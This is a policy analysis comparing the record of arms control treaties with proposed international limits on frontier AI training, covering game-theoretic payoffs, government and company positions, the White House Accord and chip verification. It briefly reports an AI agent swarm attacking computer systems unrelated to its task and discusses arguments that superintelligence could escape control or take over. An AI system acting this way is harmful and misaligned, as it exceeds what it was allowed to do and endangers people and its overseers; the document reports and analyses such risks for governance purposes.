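### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty stop anyone?

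The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Members without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Most members, however, may never have wanted nuclear weapons.

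Statistical studies disagree about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews thirteen studies, of which six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few countries have tried to build a nuclear weapon, and they kept their programmes secret, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's result.

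*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the most careful attempt to measure the effect of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty and matched members with similar non-members. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it. Their checks suggest that an unmeasured difference between the groups would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

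That is fairly strong evidence of some effect, but hidden differences between governments are likely to be large here, because a government that wants a bomb has strong reasons to hide it. CSIS therefore considers that the available data may never show how much effect the treaty had.

American pressure is the main competing explanation for nuclear restraint among members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while it was secretly exploring a bomb. It abandoned its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, which could have supplied plutonium, after the United States threatened the two countries' wider relationship. Gene Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that West Germany also gave up its nuclear ambitions because Washington threatened to withdraw its protection. If the United States pressed the same allies both to join the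 treaty and to give up the bomb, members would show more restraint than non-members even if the treaty had no effect.

Nicholas Miller adds in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions work mainly as a threat. Since the United States made that threat credible in the late 1970s, countries that depend on it have mostly avoided starting weapons programmes. The countries it later punished were therefore the ones least open to pressure. The superpowers also had their own reasons to limit the number of nuclear states. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that they used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. If so, the treaty may work less well as that dominance fades. *Durable institution under fire?* raises this danger in discussing the rise of China and the resurgence of Russia.

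But coercion and the treaty are not fully separate causes. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty and the IAEA produce credible evidence that other states can act on, but cannot enforce compliance themselves. In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had understated its plutonium production. The discovery led to UN action and to a 1994 deal with the United States that froze the country's main reactor. The deal collapsed, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

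Peh and Park count the detection as a success. By the marginal-compliance test, it was a success only to the extent that it changed what North Korea or others did. The freeze probably delayed the bomb by several years, but fourteen years of warning did not prevent it. A response window is of little use if other states are unwilling to act. An attack on North Korea risked a war in which its artillery could have shelled Seoul, and China did not want the regime to collapse.

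### Leaving when incentives change

A state that no longer wants to keep a treaty often doesn't need to cheat, because it can withdraw. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier treaties as models for one on AI and found that they mostly dealt with the departure of individual members, and that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty. Some, including the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, require a departing state to name the extraordinary events that led it to leave.

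The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and left the following June. The treaty had suited it in 1972. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) argues that the Nixon administration sought military advantage from it as well as stability and disarmament. Congress also disliked paying for missile defences, and in 1976 the United States closed the one site the treaty allowed it. By 2001 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the Bush administration was more worried about a few missiles from North Korea or Iran.

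Work on a new interceptor site in Alaska began within days of the withdrawal. The treaty had therefore been holding back at least this project, although a government that had already decided to build would have started quickly anyway. The United States eventually installed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed. But the treaty did not allow interceptors at those sites, and it banned a defense of the whole country, which these interceptors provided.

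Russia responded to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty by declaring itself free of START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had never taken effect. It still signed new arms treaties with the United States in 2002 and 2010. Chayes and Chayes had predicted hostility in every area if a state built a missile shield in breach of the ABM Treaty, so the mild reaction suggests that leaving lawfully does less damage than cheating. In 2018, however, President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to the withdrawal.

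Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the 1997 landmine ban in December 2025, Finland left in January 2026, and Poland's exit took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). They were the first countries to withdraw from the treaty, and all five governments cited the threat from Russia, which never joined.

Finland's conduct is unusually good evidence that the ban had an effect. Finland joined in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines by 2015, according to e15's *Evropa se vrací ke zbraním, které zabíjejí i desítky let po válkách*, a Czech newspaper report. It now plans to buy a million again for about €100 million, and Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million* reports that the army hopes to have domestic production by 2028. The treaty therefore led Finland to destroy mines its army had a use for, and the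 effect will last at least a year or two after Finland's membership ends. Poland, which finished destroying its own mines in 2016, wants to be able to mine its border within 48 hours.

Russia was free to use mines throughout, so reciprocity can't explain why Finland complied. Finland gave up its mines while it thought war unlikely and wanted them back when it no longer thought so. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, as have most other members, so geography doesn't fully determine the choice. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* puts the membership at about 162 and reports that Lebanon joined in 2026.

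The treaty's exit clause may have encouraged the five to leave early. Withdrawal takes six months, and if the state is at war when that period ends, it stays bound until the war is over. A government that fears an invasion therefore has to leave before it comes. Ukraine was already at war, so it said instead that it had "suspended" the treaty. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow this, according to Global Rift. Ukraine has since made and used new mines, including some dropped by drones.

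New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, saying it could not admit American inspectors while Washington sought its defeat in Ukraine (*A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Even so, both governments said they were still observing the limits.

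Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not accept. An American official quoted in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate, given China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range weapons. China refuses to join talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The United States therefore left its agreement with Russia mainly because China's build-up had made it less useful.

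Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August. At a November summit in Shenzhen, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

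How the United States and Russia act now that their nuclear treaty has expired will be some evidence of how much it restrained them. Both could quickly add hundreds of warheads to missiles they already have. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists warns in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* that each may do so for fear that the other is. If so, the treaty had been sustaining cooperation in an assurance game, where each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to show it, and its inspections and data exchanges may have mattered more than its limits.

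### What separates the cases

| Treaty | Visibility of a breach | Time to respond | Value of a head start | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | High for whole ships, low for extra tonnage | Years | Moderate | Not needed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Very low | Possibly none | Uncertain | None, and later attempts failed |
| INF Treaty | High until 2001, lower afterwards | Years | Small | Tolerable once negotiators narrowed it |
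| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Moderate | Often years | Large | Tolerable at civilian sites |
| Landmine ban | Low for hidden stocks | Short | Small | No routine inspection |
| New START | High until 2023 | Months | Small | Tolerable until relations collapsed |

The closest comparison is between the Biological Weapons Convention and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed both. The Soviet Union cheated on the first, which had no inspectors, and destroyed 1,846 missiles under the second, which had them. Different leaders were in charge, so inspection can't explain the whole difference. Biological weapons were also harder to inspect, because a weapons programme looked much like ordinary medical research and inspectors would have needed access to far more places than one missile plant.

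Visibility alone doesn't stop states from breaking or leaving a treaty. North Korea's breach was visible for more than a decade, and Finland announced its departure in advance. A treaty can survive weak inspection and slow responses where a head start doesn't matter much. A government could hide a few thousand landmines, for example, but would gain little by it.

Inspection also depends on politics. Russia tolerated American inspectors under New START for nine years, then refused them during its war with Ukraine, which the United States was arming. The sites were much the same, but Russia had more reason to fear what the Americans might do with the information. An agreement that relies on inspectors may therefore lose them when the parties trust each other least.

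These treaties offer no example of a great power gaining a decisive advantage over another by breaking out. A Soviet germ attack would still have risked nuclear retaliation, the *Yamato* could not win a war by itself, and neither Russia's new missile nor the interceptors in Alaska removed the other side's ability to strike back. The record is therefore more encouraging about breaches that leave the victim able to respond than about a breach that would leave it unable to.

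## What states stand to gain by breaking a limit on frontier AI

Some people think a lead in AI could give one great power a decisive advantage over another. Others think the technology would endanger the country that built it first as much as its rivals. A government's temptation to break a limit on training depends largely on which of these it believes.

### Three descriptions of the race

People who see a prisoner's dilemma start from the value of a lead. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations, so the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists what a country might gain if it alone had such systems, including new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and influence operations abroad. Some writers expect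 that country to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way in every field of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that this is possible, because the country would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. But a government could still be tempted by the chance of such an advantage, or fear that a rival will gain it.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) resembles an assurance game. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which gives rivals a reason to attack before it is ready. The owner might also lose control of it. A country that cares most about survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint to winning, and would race only if it didn't trust the other side.

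In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a race to build superintelligence would destroy even the winner. Developers train these systems rather than design them in detail, so they can't reliably choose what a system ends up wanting. A superintelligence with other aims would take the resources people need to live. If they are right, a country gains nothing by winning the race and should hold back even if its rival doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares still want an international ban, because a government that rejects their argument could kill everyone else too.

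### Gan's payoffs

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assigns numerical payoffs to two countries that can each pause frontier development or secretly advance. The table shows one country's payoffs before any spending on monitoring, and the other country's are the same.

| | The other pauses | The other advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race for 1.0 each although a mutual pause would give them 2.5.

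Each payoff is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, multiplied by what the country would then have, minus its costs. Survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth another 4. If both countries pause or both advance, they split control equally, so each gets 2 of the 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

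- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Unanswered breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Waiting while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

A country that breaks out accepts more danger and higher costs in return for the half of control that its rival would have had.

The following calculations are this report's own and use Gan's formula. If a lone breakout has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe, it is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 0.8. That equals the value of mutual restraint, 2.5, when *p* is 34 percent. At higher probabilities, with the other inputs unchanged, a breakout is worth less than mutual restraint. Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, so the dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each state does best by matching its rival.

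Gan assumes that one country advancing is no more dangerous than two, so with the risk of a race fixed at 40 percent, the game is an assurance game only when the breakout risk is between 34 and 40 percent. The range is wider if the race is more dangerous too. If the risk is the same whether one country advances or both do, the game remains an assurance game until that risk reaches 70 percent. At that point, half of control is worth only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to a country that joins the race, which is no more than the extra cost of advancing. Above 70 percent, the country does better to wait even while its rival advances.

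| Risk if one advances | Risk if both advance | Both pause | Breakout | Race | Wait | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% | 40% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Assurance game |
| 80% | 80% | 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | Pausing is best whatever the other does |

In this example of the assurance game, each country will pause only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to pause, so mutual restraint isn't automatic.

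These numbers are only illustrative. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, the threshold would rise from 34 to 43 percent, but it can't exceed 55 percent however much control is worth. A breakout can at most double a country's share of control, so the country can't gain from one that also halves its chance of surviving, from 90 to 45 percent.

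The danger of war lowers the risk of AI catastrophe at which a breakout stops being worthwhile. Patell and Guest warn that rivals who fear for their survival may attack a country that is about to gain a decisive lead. Suppose a breakout has a 20 percent chance of causing an AI catastrophe and, if it doesn't, a 17.5 percent chance of provoking an equally ruinous war. The chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.825 = 66 percent, exactly the break-even point.

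A breakout might also win less than full control. In Gan's simulation, a trailing country that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after it restarts. Once ahead, the cheat can no longer learn from a more advanced rival, and its research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace. The payoff of 3.2 therefore depends on the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the country can use it before the other recovers. With Gan's other inputs unchanged, a breakout beats mutual restraint only if it wins at least 78 percent of control.

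Each government's choice depends on what it believes about these risks, and the two may disagree. Suppose one puts the risk of a lone breakout at 20 percent and the other at 40. The first will advance whatever the other does. The second would prefer a mutual pause, but if it knows how the first sees the risk, it will race too, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.4. Since one unworried government is enough to start a race, evidence of danger does the most good when it persuades the less worried government.

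### What governments say and do

President Trump describes superintelligence as a large prize that carries little danger. At the White House in September he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Two weeks earlier he had called the industry's warnings a hoax and said that robots would not take over the world, The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports. A government that held these beliefs would face the prisoner's dilemma Gan describes.

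Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, held a three-day summit in Washington that ended on 26 September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which will meet again by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both measures. Neither requires either country to reduce its AI training. As the summit ended, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The agreement has almost no depth, because both governments would probably want to hear about a dangerous accident anyway. It could still help in an assurance game if it made each side better informed about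 the other.

China's government has publicly rejected a slowdown. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that its Foreign Ministry called an American proposal for one "fearmongering". According to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026), the state newspaper Global Times called it a Cold War manual for containing China. Singer thinks the rejection probably reflects rivalry with the United States rather than a permanent position, and that it may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In Gan's terms, such evidence would raise Beijing's estimate of *p*.

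David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has a different objection to an international limit. He wrote on 13 September that China is "very unlikely to join a global agreement" (quoted in Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Because this objection is about whether China would sign, better inspection would answer it only if the lack of inspection was what kept China out. In June, Sacks put the American lead that a pause would endanger at six to nine months and said that "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Trump claimed a much longer lead in September.

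None of these statements is strong evidence of what the governments want. A state that would accept mutual restraint may sound unwilling to get better terms, and a state that is ahead has reason to play down dangers that might justify a limit.

The Trump administration seems to value the American lead in AI highly, but not above everything else. The United States bars sales to China of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. But Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, and his administration has not cracked down hard on smuggling through Southeast Asia, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. China supplies rare earths that American weapons need, and could restrict them in response to tighter controls. A government that believed there would be no second place in the AI race would probably accept that risk.

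China has avoided the H200 to develop its own chips, and Xi is spending heavily to become self-sufficient. We would expect this both from a country that wants to win and from one that would rather both sides held back but thinks the United States won't. In both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, a state that expects its rival to race will race. We could tell the two apart only by seeing what a government did when it was confident of its rival's restraint, and neither government has been in that position.

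Some American proposals try to combine a lead in AI with an agreement. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes extending the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, while developing verification technology so that governments that distrust each other can make agreements. The plan is coherent, but the Chinese government cannot tell from the lead itself whether the United States wants it for bargaining or for domination.

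Patell and Guest explain why a country could not easily reassure its rivals by promising not to abuse its power. It would make the promise before it had that power, and the gains from breaking it could later be far larger than any penalty the country had accepted in advance. Its leaders may also change, or want different things once they are dominant. Patell and Guest still think reassurance could help, because a rival that is unsure whether dominance is even possible needs less reassurance.

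On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. No government says it wants to lose control of AI, so a promise to keep it would change little by itself. Disclosure and independent checks could change more, because they might require governments or companies to reveal what they would rather hide.

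### Why companies ask for limits

The proposal that China rejected came from a company, Anthropic. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that developers must improve AI models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

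Amodei's plan stopped short of a halt. Companies would first give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". In the same essay, he urged tighter controls on chips for China and a democratic lead "as large as possible", NDTV reports. Global Times therefore had some basis for its complaint, even if his fears about safety are sincere.

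A company earns revenue from a better model and may be liable for the harm it does, while a government cares more about military power and public safety. David Sacks appealed to the companies' incentives when he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down if their unreleased models were frightening, since customers want reliable products and a damaging cyberattack could lead to enormous liability claims. He argued that refusing would show the companies really wanted rules to protect their position. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes his remarks at length.

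He may be right that caution is partly good business. But his inference about the companies' motives holds only if slowing down benefits a company regardless of what its competitors do. In a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by doing it alone. Slowing down alone would also achieve little because, as Leicht points out, the world faces almost as much risk as before if one major developer refuses to join. Companies that coordinate may face legal trouble too, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

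The companies have strong reasons to continue. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic, in its leaked share prospectus, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI, whose chief executive had backed Amodei's call, was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding and presented products designed to make AI more independent. Companies in a race would behave this way whether or not they wanted it to stop.

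Foreign governments may see little difference between AI companies and the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power. The Pentagon has also awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A voluntary slowdown by these companies might therefore reassure Beijing a little, but it wouldn't bind Washington, which could turn to another supplier.

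### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a one-page commitment by companies and not a treaty. Trump called it "morally binding". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of controls and audits:

- controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking
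- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

These layers do not limit how much compute a company may use, how capable its models may become or how fast it may improve them, so a company could comply in full and still race. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so companies can choose different ones.

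In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, criticises the pact for saying that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The signatories later say, more firmly, that the companies "are committed to doing this". But the pact has no penalty, and the companies have the same commercial reasons as before to keep pushing ahead.

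Applying the marginal-compliance test means estimating what the signatories would have done without the accord. Seventeen days before the accord, Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day that "we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Both had offered evaluators access like an employee's, which is more than the accord calls for. By mid-September, Meta's head of AI had said that the company was rapidly increasing the share of its work devoted to alignment, research on making models do what people intend.

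Anthropic announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, now had such access, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. The accord probably had only a small effect on their compliance, because both companies were carrying out earlier promises, though signing it publicly may have made it harder for them to back out.

Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia would be more informative. If any of them admits an outside auditor that it would otherwise have kept out, the accord has had an effect. One could compare them with companies whose leaders came to the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft is one example, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it was present. Selection would be a problem here too, because companies that already planned audits had less reason to refuse to sign.

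In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies on matters such as testing, security and research. These were more detailed than the 2026 accord. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, scored sixteen companies' compliance based on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little above half. On protecting model weights, the files of learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

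A low score may mean that a company did nothing, or that it acted without disclosing it, which is quite likely for security measures. A high score may reflect what the company would have done anyway. The 2023 record therefore roughly measures visible compliance, but not whether companies changed their conduct. The 2026 accord may leave outsiders with even less to score, because its auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

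## Proposed limits on AI training, put to the test

The White House Accord leaves companies free to train models of any size, but several research groups have drafted international agreements that would restrict training. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, gives the same limits and the same notice period for leaving. A parallel text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has nearly the same definitions, but they include no numerical limits on training.

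### The draft agreement

The United States and China would lead the agreement and invite every other country to join. Its central rule would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it first, show inspectors the code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep running their existing models but could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

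This would be a deep agreement, because the ban starts below the amount of computation companies already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models were above 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. Three other proposals would start the ban higher, one at 10²⁵ FLOP and two at 10²⁷, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

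Outsiders can't easily observe a calculation, so the draft relies on controlling chips. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip, would have to place it at a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster too small to declare would take a long time to reach the banned amount of computation. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the declared sites and check what the chips were used for there. If the inspectors couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

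The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable, make them much cheaper to train, help people train them outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. The restrictions would last until the world could develop superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus, so either country could veto a surprise inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the information the agreement's technical staff collect and letting each investigate with its own intelligence services. Any party with credible evidence of a breach could respond by itself, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks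 or military strikes on AI hardware. The other parties would promise not to retaliate for a measured response.

The main alternative is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends rather than predicts. In that scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when models reach the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and researchers work in the open. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", rather than a single year.

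The two plans differ most over when to stop training. MIRI's draft would stop it below the present frontier, while Plan A would let models become far more capable first. Waiting restricts companies less now and gives inspectors years to develop their methods. But Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do AI research, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train its successor, and its use is much harder to check.

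### Whose conduct each term would change

Suppose 190 states joined MIRI's agreement, and only the United States and China would otherwise have hosted training above the limit. If both broke the ban, 188 of the 190 would still comply, a rate of 99 percent, but the ban would have had no effect. The marginal-compliance test therefore has to measure the conduct of the few parties that each term would constrain.

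| Term | Who would have to change | Who would mostly comply anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Frontier developers, mostly American and Chinese | Nearly all other states |
| Permission from 10²² FLOP | Smaller developers and some university laboratories | Hobbyists |
| Declared sites for chips | Cloud companies, universities, armed forces | Owners of a few chips |
| Tracking of new chips | Chipmakers and their customers | States that neither make nor buy many AI chips |
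| Research limits | Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers | People who apply AI to particular tasks |
| Responses to a breach | Possibly nobody | States already willing to use sanctions or force |

The United States now bars sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The draft would change that by normally allowing members to sell AI chips to one another, and access to those chips would be a real reward for joining. But sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both countries, so the United States could go on refusing to sell it.

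The clause on military action would probably change little. As Scher and colleagues point out, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without any such clause. The promise not to retaliate would be new, but a government whose data centres had just been destroyed would have strong reason to break it. The clause could still deter a breach if it convinced a government that an attack would follow.

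The protection for whistleblowers is similarly weak, because a government that is hiding a project is unlikely to protect the employee who exposes it. The draft's offer of asylum abroad, which covers the employee's family, is more useful because it doesn't depend on the cheating government.

Neither government is close to accepting these terms. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist and suggest that the two countries start with declarations, shared information and secure lines between officials. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September resembles one of those early steps.

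### How well the design fits the problem

MIRI's draft has many of the features that rational-design theory predicts. The theory expects states to centralize when they are strongly tempted to defect and unsure what others are doing, and the draft creates a technical body to collect declarations and coordinate inspections. The theory also expects large contributors to get more control, and the draft gives the United States and China all the votes. Finally, it expects terms to be easy to adjust when nobody knows how a technology will develop, and the draft lets the technical body change the limits without a new treaty.

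The theory predicts that an agreement will have few members when the temptation to defect is strong, but MIRI wants every country to join, since leaving out one that could build superintelligence would defeat the purpose. The theory also predicts that tempted states will link more issues, but the draft links very little apart from access to chips. A deal that also covered tariffs or rare earths might give each government more to lose by cheating.

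Better algorithms let developers achieve the same capability with less compute, so the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would become looser every year if it stayed fixed. The head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. A government that wanted a looser agreement could get one by refusing to approve each reduction. If the limit instead fell automatically unless both governments voted to stop it, the more cautious government would have the veto.

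The draft also follows the rule that worked for oil tankers by regulating equipment that inspectors can find. But a ship with separate ballast tanks has little reason to dump oily water, whereas the same AI chip can run a permitted model or train a banned one, so inspectors would also have to check how the chips are used.

### What inspectors could check

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three parts, and an agreement can fail on any one of them. Governments have to stop monitored chips from doing banned work, monitor every new chip, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

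*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes verification measures for three groups of chips. For monitored chips, the measures include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors inside and outside the chips, and cryptographic proof that a training run was the one its developer declared. For new chips, they include factory inspections and a register of locations. For undeclared chips, they include satellite and aerial surveillance, records of power use, interviews, and protection for whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten list these measures alongside those in seven other proposals.

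Tracking new chips is probably the easiest part, because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is developing its own supply chain, but as a member it would have to admit inspectors to its factories.

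Checking what a known chip is doing is harder. Governments can station inspectors at the site and have the chips turned off if in doubt, which is crude but works. More convenient methods would let permitted work continue. For example, inspectors could limit the speed of connections between chips, because training with the algorithms of 2025 needed much faster connections than running a finished model did. They could also rerun part of a declared job and compare the results. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips with built-in monitoring secure against a competent government would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might be ready within months.

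The search for undeclared chips fails first as the compute needed for a breach falls. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could find most data centres with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s or more, provided nobody was trying to hide them. Detection gets much worse below that size. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings that house only 15 percent of them. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, and the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public images.

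MIRI's limit for an undeclared cluster is 16 H100s. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours at the speed MIRI assumes. Inspectors could therefore enforce the limit on companies that declare their chips, long before inspectors could be confident that a government had declared all of its own.

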